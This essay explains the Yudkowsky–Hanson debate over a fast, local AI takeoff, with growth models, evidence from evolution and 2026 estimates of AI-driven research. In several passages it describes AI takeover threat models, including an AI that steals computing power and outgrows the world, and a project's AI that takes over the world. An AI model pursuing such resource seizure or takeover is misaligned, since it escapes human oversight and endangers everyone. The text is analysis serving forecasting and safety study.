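# Yudkowsky's later replies to Hanson on AI takeoff: "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" and "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate"

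## What Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about before 2013

The foom debate is a dispute over whether a single artificial intelligence (AI) project could improve fast enough to outgrow the rest of the world combined. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this could happen, while Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks it very unlikely. They debated it on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. Yudkowsky returned to it in a long technical report in 2013 and a short post in 2017.

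Hanson stated the point at issue most plainly in 2017. He accepted that an economy built on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one system's abilities could surpass those of everyone else at the time across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. His doubt did not extend to a boom shared by thousands of firms.

The idea behind the dispute goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could then build an even smarter one. MIRI's *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* (2013) summarizes Good's idea as a process that might continue until the machines far exceeded human intelligence. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

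"Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI's very fast rise from modest to far beyond human ability. He expected recursive self-improvement to drive it, with an AI improving AI and each gain helping to find the next. A takeoff is local if one project outgrows the rest of the world combined, and global if many projects rise together. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces Hanson's fullest description of the local case. In it, a small team with resources that are tiny on a world scale finds a big innovation in AI software, which quickly leads it to several related ones. Within days to months, the team's AI is better than everyone else combined at innovating or stealing, and takes over the world.

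Most of the argument took place in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog the two men then shared, after a first exchange that June. The posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both men thought machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century, considered the risks enormous, and wanted somebody to work on making it friendly. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%.

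### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky argued in "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" that whatever does the improving had so far stayed almost fixed while its products got better. Brains did not redesign the natural selection that built them, and the human brains that built science and technology are still much like the ones that invented farming. He acknowledged exceptions, such as sex, which changed how evolution searches. Writing and science also changed how people think, but he thought those changes were shallow compared with rewriting the brain itself. He argued that an AI capable of AI research would have no such fixed layer. If it found a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories than the one it ran on, it could install the new one and attack the next problem with a better memory.

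Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. If an investor spends the interest every year, the total collected grows linearly, y = m·t. If the investor uses the interest to buy more bonds, the growth rate is proportional to the holding, dy/dt = m·y, which gives compound interest, y = e^(m·t). In general, feeding the output back into the process replaces y = f(t) with dy/dt = f(y). Human progress already looked roughly exponential to Yudkowsky with brains held constant. With this feedback added, he expected it either to fizzle out or to go foom. A gradual takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he thought improbable.

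This last step is weaker than the rest, because closing the loop changes the equation but doesn't determine f. If f(y) is the square root of y, then y grows with the square of time, which is faster than a straight line but slower than compound interest. Any power of y between zero and one gives the same kind of steady growth, so this family of curves includes a wide range of cases between a fizzle and an explosion. Yudkowsky did not believe that such equations could describe a real AI, and he kept to qualitative predictions. He preferred the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction with a multiplier k, which returns in the 2013 report. Both the equations and the analogy require an estimate of how much further improvement each improvement produces, and in 2008 a large part of his evidence on that came from apes.

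In "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees. By his figures, the two species share 95% of their DNA. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. These differences are modest compared with the difference in what the two species can do. He concluded that natural selection, searching blindly and with roughly constant effort, did not run into sharply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. He also concluded that general intelligence may have a threshold, past which a few final design changes make a mind far more powerful. He called this second conclusion only a light suggestion, because humans and chimpanzees diverged long enough ago for many changes to accumulate.

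Both conclusions rest on a view about architecture, which in this dispute means the basic design of a mind or program, as opposed to the knowledge and detailed parts it accumulates. Yudkowsky held that intelligence was mostly architecture and that architecture was mostly deep insights. On this view, a project that found the right insight could pull ahead of the others very fast, especially since computers are easy to add. Hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, but he suggested that a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

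Yudkowsky thought the gains would stay with one project because AIs of different designs cannot easily trade parts. He argued that an AI can change its own source code far more easily than it can sell the change to an AI written on other principles. He noted that researchers starting a new program could sometimes get data from others, but did not buy what another program had already learned. He allowed that this might change and left it to Hanson to show that it would. He had also put the timescale of a foom at weeks or hours, then conceded that his argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson replied that two years might give the world a year to destroy the AI, if anyone could see it. Yudkowsky thought two years of secrecy would be difficult but hardly unheard-of.

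### Hanson's case

Hanson based his forecast on the long record of growth, which he saw as steady except for a few jumps to a faster mode: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Going by those jumps, he estimated that another would be substantially overdue within a century. It would take a few years at most and leave an economy that doubled every week to month.

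Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's use of the outside view, which forecasts from the record of similar cases. Human brains did all the thinking during the recent part of that record, and he saw no reason to expect the trend to continue if its cause changed. Hanson relied on the trend cautiously, giving a quarter to a half chance that it would not continue roughly as it had. That seems about right for a trend based on four events. They also disagreed about which events to include, as Yudkowsky would have left out farming and industry and kept the origin of life and the origin of human minds.

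A growth rate cannot show whether a takeoff will be local, so Hanson looked at who had gained from earlier jumps. The first life on Earth seems to have wiped out every rival form, and humans left chimpanzees far behind. The first farmers and the first industrialists had much smaller leads, which he attributed mainly to information leaking. Neighbours could copy a farm or a factory, but chimpanzees could not copy language. He expected information to leak in the next jump too. This expectation conflicts with Yudkowsky's claim that minds of different design cannot trade improvements.

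Hanson also distrusted Yudkowsky's concepts because nobody had tested them on familiar cases. He wrote in "Test Near, Apply Far" that it is too easy to invent a new theory for a distant and unknown event. A theory should first work on cases where there is plenty to check it against. One such case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. His team did this, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If self-improving tools could put one team far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's team had the chance to show it, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

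Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak, and Kaj Sotala's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky gives the arithmetic. If a tool gets 50% better but accounts for only 5% of the team's performance, the team improves by 2.5%, perhaps too little to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half of the performance, the gain is 25%. Engelbart's team did most of their work in their heads, where tools like the mouse couldn't help. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on how large a share of the research an AI can do, and that share could rise slowly.

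Hanson thought intelligence depended mainly on knowledge. He took seriously the lesson that AI researcher Douglas Lenat drew from Eurisko, a self-modifying program of the 1980s, that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat went on to build Cyc, an enormous hand-written store of common-sense facts. Yudkowsky thought its contents were fake knowledge, strings of words with no understanding behind them. In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. He argued that New York works well because people got many details right, and that no one expects a brilliant theory of cities to let one builder suddenly outdo all the others. He thought minds also had many parts that depend on one another, and so were best improved gradually.

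Hanson therefore read the ape evidence differently, arguing that humans beat chimpanzees chiefly through culture. Language let people pass on precisely what they had learned, and free hands and wide ranges gave them more use for it. Culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of the abilities that support it, so a small difference in brains could have taken one species past that threshold. Knowledge that used to be lost with each death then began to accumulate. On this view, that can happen only once, so anyone who predicts a second leap of the same kind has to name something else that is now continually lost and that an AI would save. Yudkowsky tried to answer this in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013).

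In Hanson's main scenario, ems, which are software emulations of scanned human brains, would arrive before hand-coded AI. In "Emulations Go Foom" he imagined heavy investment and many failed projects before one produced an emulation that was sane and willing to work. He did not expect the leader to be much more than a year ahead. Making ems cheap would take thousands of small improvements, and the revenue from selling them would be too tempting to put off. Once ems cost less than human workers, firms could copy them by the million, and the economy would settle into a new, faster mode of growth. Some people would become extremely rich, but no single project would own the world.

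Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, thought this was far too optimistic. He argued that a government or firm could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies with the same aims, which would be more unified than any cartel in history. Hanson answered that even twins fight and that ideologues split into factions. The exchange matters because copying could produce a local takeoff without any deep insight into architecture.

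### From the live debate to the 2013 report

In June 2011, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. The audience went from 45 for and 40 against to 32 for and 33 against, with many more undecided than before. Hanson claimed little credit for the swing because, he said, contrarians usually win such votes. In his write-up, he reduced the disagreement to how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. He also calls this lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes from a few large innovations instead of many small ones.

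Hanson's last statement before "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" was "Foom Debate, Again", of 18 February 2013. In June 2012 Yudkowsky had complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its favourite analogy and refuses to consider any other, and had named the farming and industrial revolutions as Hanson's. Hanson denied believing in one true analogy. He said past jumps in growth gave him a useful but weak starting estimate: such events are very rare, their gains have spread more and more equally, and they seem to have come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. Dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but overall growth had sped up suddenly and permanently only three times. Hanson saw an AI's ability to redesign minds as one more factor. He agreed that it could make a difference, but he wanted a reason, in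 terms economists had already found useful, to think it unusually likely to cause a jump.

Yudkowsky would not accept that count, because he did not see a mind redesigning itself as one factor among dozens. Hanson did allow that his approach might need to change. He wrote that economics should shape how people think about AI growth "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth".

Ten weeks later, on 29 April 2013, MIRI released Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 93-page technical report. It became the 62nd and last chapter of the debate book, which came out as a free e-book that September. A blogger at Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson on a gradual and decentralised takeoff, and was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. The second text, "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate", is a short post that Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017 in response to a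 new program that had taught itself to play the board game Go.

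## Returns on cognitive reinvestment: what the 2013 report asks and how it could be measured

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much further cognitive ability an AI gains when it uses the ability it already has to improve itself. He calls this the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI could use its ability to buy more computers, design faster ones or write better algorithms, and each of these may yield a different return. Yudkowsky first wants to know how fast an AI could improve if it tried as hard as it could, since there is little point in restraining an AI that would improve slowly anyway. He therefore sets aside whether an AI would want to improve and whether anyone would stop it. He deliberately leaves "intelligence" loosely defined, as whatever lets people play chess, price bonds and invent guns, which avoids a dispute over words but provides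 no quantity to measure.

### The multiplier k

Yudkowsky explained the question by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The multiplier k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is below 1, the reaction levels off or dies away, and if k is above 1, it grows exponentially. For an AI, k is the average further improvement that each unit of improvement causes.

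Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons in it doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, released by the later breakdown of fission products. k was 0.9946 for the prompt neutrons, which fission releases at once, so the reaction could not grow without the delayed ones. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 28 minutes of growth would have taken 1.4 seconds. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends on how long each round of reinvestment takes as well as on k. An AI that rewrites its own code may see returns sooner than one that needs new chip factories, which take years to build.

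Yudkowsky used Fermi's nuclear pile as an analogy, not as evidence about minds. Fermi understood uranium well enough to predict when the reaction would sustain itself. Nobody understands thinking that well, so Yudkowsky hoped only to find out which of three broad cases applies.

If k is below 1, the result is a fizzle. The argument for a k below 1 is that most search problems get exponentially harder, so an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only about log(w). Reinvesting that gain gives log(w + log(w)). If w is a million, log(w) is about 13.8, and reinvestment adds only 0.000014. In that case, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one, and AI would cost too much to replace most skilled workers. A k closer to 1 would allow more growth. At 0.9, one unit of improvement leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, for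 a total of ten.

If k is slightly above 1, growth is steady, which Yudkowsky calls combustion. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades as clever people reinvested their gains, and on this view switching from brains to silicon makes no difference. A single AI would be tiny beside an economy of seven billion people, so most improvements to AI would come from everyone else. Growth would speed up gradually as AIs took over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed this rough view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

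An explosion requires a k well above 1 and fast reinvestment. As in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could use its gains to improve its own mind, which people have never been able to do, and that human evolution showed the returns would be high. He imagined an AI that rewrites its software, buys or steals far more computing power, and eventually learns to design molecular machinery, which it uses to build faster processors.

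### Researchers who run on the chips they improve

Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power. The chart showed the trend continuing at the same rate even after a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backwards, because engineers produce the trend and faster engineers should therefore speed it up.

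Suppose chips double in speed for every 18 months that researchers spend working on them, and the researchers are programs running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third 4.5 months and so on. These times add up to 36 months, at which point the speed would become infinite.

The limit comes sooner if the researchers benefit from every small gain at once. Let s be the speed of the chips, starting at 1, let T be the time the researchers experience, and let t be calendar time, both in months. Then

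s = 2^(T/18) and dT/dt = s,

which together give ds/dt = (ln 2/18)·s². The solution is s = 1/(1 − t·ln 2/18), and this becomes infinite at t = 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.

Yudkowsky did not believe the 36-month figure. He used it only to argue that research should go substantially faster if researchers can use its results to speed themselves up. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds a version of the same example in a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, and shows that reaching infinite speed depends on the time for each round of improvement shrinking toward zero. If each new generation of chips doubles the speed but takes at least three months to arrive, the steps take 18, 9, 4.5, 3, 3, 3 months and so on. Growth then settles into an exponential six times as fast as the original. Ord thinks some such minimum is very likely. If so, research would still go substantially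 faster, as Yudkowsky argued, but its speed would never become infinite.

Yudkowsky also made the bolder claim that human engineers would never have managed exponential progress if chips got harder to improve along any regular curve steep enough to prevent an intelligence explosion. This would follow if human effort had stayed constant. But he notes that Intel put in exponentially more researcher-hours, so a growing workforce accounts for part of the progress.

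### Trends and their causes

Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works well for familiar things. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining this year's shopping in detail. He argued against using the outside view for AI, citing a 1976 argument by the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US central bank was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the bank let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the trade-off changed. Lucas concluded that forecasters need microfoundations, the underlying causes of a relationship like this one, because the relationship may not hold when those causes change.

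Yudkowsky applied this Lucas critique to every trend that human brains had produced. He imagined minds running a million times as fast as ours, which could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and asked whether they would still take 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. It is hard to believe they would, even allowing for the time it takes to build things. But the critique is only a reason to distrust the old trend, and doesn't provide a new one.

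Hanson worried that nobody has a measure of how "difficult" the next chip is or how much "knowledge" it needs, though anyone can count the transistors on a chip. Neither idea had therefore passed his test of working first on familiar cases. His own model of an em economy avoided them by increasing only the number of minds. Yudkowsky thought larger, faster and above all better-designed minds would matter more than extra ones, since no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. Commenting on a draft, Hanson said that leaving these effects out of a model did not mean he thought them negligible, and that every model has to leave out important factors. Yudkowsky agreed, but pointed out that all the effects Hanson had omitted would raise the growth rate. That is a good reason to think Hanson's figures are too low, but it doesn't show by how much.

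Yudkowsky also repeated his complaint about reference class tennis, this time with more examples. Kurzweil chose Moore's Law over Hanson's jumps in economic growth, while an online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky argued that people who disagree about causes can at least check their claims against evidence, but he did not know what to do with two people who insist on different reference classes. He conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

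Yudkowsky therefore proposed a programme in three steps. Researchers would first write each position in the debate as its own set of growth curves relating investment to output, and state which curves history rules out. They would then combine the positions in a common model and tabulate which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The third step was much more ambitious. Researchers would build a range of models broad enough to include something like the truth, give more weight to the simple and regular ones, update them on the historical record, and read off probabilities. Yudkowsky left this as an open problem, about the size of a PhD thesis or larger. He mostly expected the answer to be that AI would go foom, or "more probably for early modeling attempts, 'Dunno'".

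### A growth equation with returns that can be estimated

Later researchers took up the problem with an equation that economists already used to study innovation in ordinary industries. This goes some way towards meeting Hanson's demand for concepts that have proved useful elsewhere. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI research. If A is the level of AI software and L is the amount of research labour, then

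dA/dt = A^(1−b) · L^a.

Here a describes how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, and b describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AIs do all the research, and better software lets the same computers run proportionally more of them. Then L = cA for some constant c, and the growth rate of software is

(1/A) · dA/dt = c^a · A^(a−b).

This rate rises as A rises only if a is greater than b. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if a is smaller, growth slows. Researchers usually report the ratio r = a/b, for which the dividing line is 1. An r above 1 gives faster-than-exponential growth, unlike a constant k above 1, which gives exponential growth, as in Fermi's pile.

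The equation shows that an early objection to the 2013 report depends on how quickly research gets harder, which has to be determined from data. The objection was that an AI that made itself 10% smarter would merely work 10% faster, so its growth would be exponential and slow, like the economy's. Growth stays exponential only if each 10% gain takes 10% more work than the one before, which is the case a = b = 1. If the work increases faster than that, growth is slower than exponential. If every gain takes the same amount of work and the first takes a year, the second takes 1/1.1 of a year, the third takes 1/1.21, and the whole infinite series is over in 11 years.

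If software and labour have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour. Yudkowsky notes that computing power doubled faster than Intel's spending on developing and making chips, which suggests an r above 1 and so supports his view. But Intel's spending also covered factories, and an AI that replaced only the researchers would get a lower return.

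For AI software, Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill, who in 2025 measured labour by the number of people publishing papers in a field. Their central estimates of r for three fields were between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging their results gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. This assumes that AIs do all the research, that r stays at this level and that nothing else slows progress.

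Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the assumption of full automation and gets two conditions for an explosion instead of one. AI must take over research tasks quickly enough, or the tasks left to humans will hold up the rest. It must also become efficient quickly enough, or a fixed stock of computers will be spread over more tasks without doing more total work. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. The estimate for taking over tasks leaves more margin, at 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

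Tadepalli compares the efficiency figure with earlier ones from Ho and Whitfill, from Davidson and Houlden (2025) and from Erdil and colleagues (2024):

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI models at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
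| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The chess figure is a little awkward for Yudkowsky, who had listed the fast improvement of chess programs as a possibly relevant fact. In Tadepalli's simulations, both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The result is close to the "Dunno" that Yudkowsky expected. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast efficiency improves.

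The true returns could be lower or higher than these estimates. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover. Some of the progress credited to better software may have come from larger computers, and would disappear if AI had to improve on a fixed amount of computing power. The true returns could be higher because most estimates ignore the improvements that developers add after a model's main training.

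Even a good estimate of r would not settle the debate, for two reasons. First, Ord shows that returns over a limited period cannot establish whether growth will become explosive, because that depends on later returns, which must eventually fall as AI approaches physical limits. Second, the estimates describe whole fields of research, so an r above 1 could mean that everyone's AI improves faster and faster together. Such a global takeoff would not support Yudkowsky's position against Hanson.

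Scarce computing power could also prevent an explosion, because researchers need it to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how easily research labour can substitute for it, and get opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labour substitutes well, so AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computers by thinking harder. In their other model, which accounts for experiments that have to grow along with the largest AI systems, labour hardly substitutes at all, and more AI researchers would achieve little without more computers. Nobody yet knows how large the experiments need to be. If they must keep growing, AI would have to wait for new chips and data centres, and its returns would arrive late, like Fermi's delayed neutrons. Tadepalli's model omits this limit, so the 49% figure may be too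 high.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. Anthropic published such evidence in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. As Tadepalli describes it, the company divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time each took, and rated how far AI had automated them. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of the work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

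That is a very fast rise, but AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If AI did its 26% instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a case at Anthropic, where Claude produced so much code that human review became the bottleneck. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled.

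Even with a good measure of how much AI raises staff productivity, people could disagree widely about how much it speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a gain of about 40-fold, but suggests that about fivefold would be enough if it meant that people did their work five times as fast.

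Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. It dates the change to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI-led research probably did not cause the change, because AI still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025.

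According to Chan and colleagues, Google also reports using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas, and OpenAI reports using it in practically every part of the company. These reports don't measure how much AI speeds up research. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

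## Whether evolution, science and trade show that returns are high

Yudkowsky had no estimates like these in 2013, so he looked for evidence in history. He argued that evolution had improved the brains of hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) without sharply diminishing returns, and that an AI able to redesign itself would make similar gains much faster. He also argued that better minds achieve far more than extra minds, and that the first project to succeed would keep its gains. Each claim depends on different evidence, and some are better supported than others.

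### What hominid evolution shows

If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the later steps of human evolution should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. But by the figures Yudkowsky used, about 3.2 million years separate the ape-like *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us. He acknowledged that the dates of three fossils don't show how much more intelligent each species was than the one before. He answered, admittedly with some hand-waving, that brain sizes, throat shapes, tools and campfires all seem to show steady or slightly accelerating progress.

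Yudkowsky's argument from energy is better. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which evolution could have used for something else, such as the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If more thinking were of little use, the brain should then shrink, just as people whose rooms are already bright enough spend less on lighting once they have efficient bulbs. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concluded that better design had made extra brain tissue more valuable. This is an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use.

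This counts against the view that every small gain in intelligence needs an exponential increase in hardware, since a fourfold increase was enough. But Yudkowsky admitted that we can infer very little from it about the size of the returns. Evolution also selects for having offspring rather than for intelligence, and greater intelligence doesn't always lead to more children, as with John von Neumann, his usual example of extreme intelligence, who had only one.

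Population genetics gives a rough limit on how far the returns can have fallen. A mutation that gives its bearers a reproductive advantage s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do it, where N is the size of the population. With s = 0.03 and N = 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is

2 × 13.12 / 0.03 ≈ 875 generations,

or about 22,000 years at 25 years a generation. If the advantage is ten times smaller, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 220,000 years. Mutations with tiny benefits therefore hardly ever spread. Yudkowsky argued that if each improvement to the brain had brought much less benefit than the last, hominid intelligence would have stopped improving. He allowed one exception. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a slight mental advantage can bring a large reproductive one,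 and an AI working on a technical problem gets no such bonus.

Selection may also have started to favour intelligence only late. As hominids did more with their brains, their survival depended more on intelligence, so 1.8 million years could include an enormous amount of selection for it. Yudkowsky thought selection had almost certainly intensified, and cited a 2007 claim that human genetic change had sped up a hundredfold since farming began. But he argued that complex organs still have to evolve in sequence, because a gene that helps only alongside another gene cannot spread until the other is common. That would explain why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains. He conceded that stronger selection could account for the apparent acceleration, so the record gives no reason to think that returns increased. This left him with the more modest claim that returns did not fall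 sharply.

Yudkowsky also argued that falling returns would have let other species catch up with humans. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has far better poison than all the others. This argument is less convincing, because Hanson's cultural threshold would also leave one species far ahead, even if brains were getting harder to improve.

Another worry is that intelligence may be extremely hard to evolve. Our own existence doesn't rule this out, since nobody is around to notice the planets where it failed. Yudkowsky answered with a result from Hanson's own work. If many burglars each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock usually takes longer than that, the few who succeed will have spent about as long on the hardest lock as on the others. Any very hard steps in our own evolution should likewise be spread about evenly over the history of life, and the hominid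 period is too short to be one of them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different problem in "Takeoff speeds" (2018). *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats him as Hanson's successor on the gradual side of the debate. Christiano argued, in a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes, that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees mainly for using technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes might have made them much better at all three. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises his point as saying that evolution optimises for fitness, which sometimes raises intelligence. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so Christiano expected usefulness to improve much more smoothly.

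A commenter on the forum question *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* thought such changes probably did exist, since humans evolved somehow, and that the real issue was whether people building AI would fail to find them. That seems right. Christiano's argument weakens the case for a sudden leap, because many people are now searching for such changes, and a leap would need one that all of them had overlooked. It does not show that returns are low, and it even suggests that simple changes to a mind can bring very large gains.

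### Why an AI might stall or break through

Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on hominids to become more intelligent, whereas a self-improving mind would apply more pressure as its intelligence grew. Yudkowsky therefore predicted that any such mind, without outside help, would either get stuck or undergo a fast intelligence explosion. Some minds in between would make slow, steady progress, but he thought this range need not be wide, and that a mind within it would be moving towards an explosion anyway.

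Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion might start with a machine much less capable than the one Good had imagined, which far surpassed every human. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced humans after something like 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. An AI could be a worse designer than human programmers and still be far better than blind search, and it could use each improvement immediately to look for the next. *Homo erectus*, by contrast, did not choose the next changes to its own design.

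Yudkowsky's prediction is hard to test because it applies to a mind working alone, while AI systems now improve with the help of large human staffs. Anthropic, for example, estimated that AI did 26% of its model research in August 2026. The prediction doesn't cover the case where humans and AI share the work, in which progress can speed up gradually for years as the AI's share rises, without stalling or exploding.

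Yudkowsky also said he would be astonished if engineers needed eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach ours. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure, so he thought of human intelligence as a small addition to a large shared base. If the second step did take that long, he would conclude that the engineers had matched *Homo erectus* by some method that did not extend to human abilities. Today's language models learned largely from human writing and never passed through anything like a *Homo erectus* stage, so their progress is a poor test of his curve.

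Hanson objected that humans outdid chimpanzees by sharing knowledge, which a species can start doing only once. Scientists also disagree about this. Stout and Hecht (2017) describe two kinds of explanation for the unusual extent of human culture, one of which mainly credits the evolution of greater intelligence in individuals. Yudkowsky accepted that the same achievement shouldn't be counted twice, so if large populations and writing explain nuclear weapons, better brains explain less of them. But he thought the causes worked together, and that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could pass on everything they knew.

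His main reply was that humans may be only just over the threshold. People still pass on skills slowly, through speech and years of schooling, while AIs might copy a complete skill from one to another. Hanson had demanded an example of something that people keep losing and an AI would save, and skill is one, because an expert's skill is largely lost when the expert dies. Yudkowsky himself raised the best objection to this reply, which is that going from no sharing to 1% might matter far more than going from 1% to 99%. In that case, a thousand AIs that shared perfectly could still lose to a hundred million people who shared badly. He answered that printing seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing, although it came much later.

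Yudkowsky was willing to believe that our ancestors had crossed important thresholds in general intelligence, but not that humans had reached the final one. Some people try and fail to learn linear algebra, which suggests that higher levels are possible. Humans also cannot add hardware to their brains or rewrite their own code, and they make mistakes in long chains of reasoning. These limits make further large gains plausible, although they don't show that any would be as large as the gain that separated us from chimpanzees.

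In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson said that language and culture seemed to have come from several modest improvements to the brain, but that important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains would influence his view. Yudkowsky has little such evidence to offer, because he thought most of the difference between these brains lay in their algorithms and stressed that gross anatomy had hardly changed. If he is right, the evidence is in details of wiring that are hard to see.

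### Better minds against more minds

Given a fixed amount of computing power, an AI project could run more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed ones. Yudkowsky ranked the options informally as

quantity < (size, speed) < quality.

Yudkowsky argued that a hundred people working for a year usually cannot do what ten people do in ten years, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. He also doubted that ten times as many researchers would help if each had a brain one-fifth the size. He admitted to "considerable handwaving", but asked whether anyone really thought he was wrong. In his comment on the draft, Hanson discussed factors left out of models and did not dispute the ranking.

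Faster thinking speeds up work only if thinking is the bottleneck. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly spend longer waiting for telescopes. But Yudkowsky noted that most laboratories close at night, and would not if their instruments were the bottleneck. AI research may be more like astronomy than he expected, since its experiments need scarce computers.

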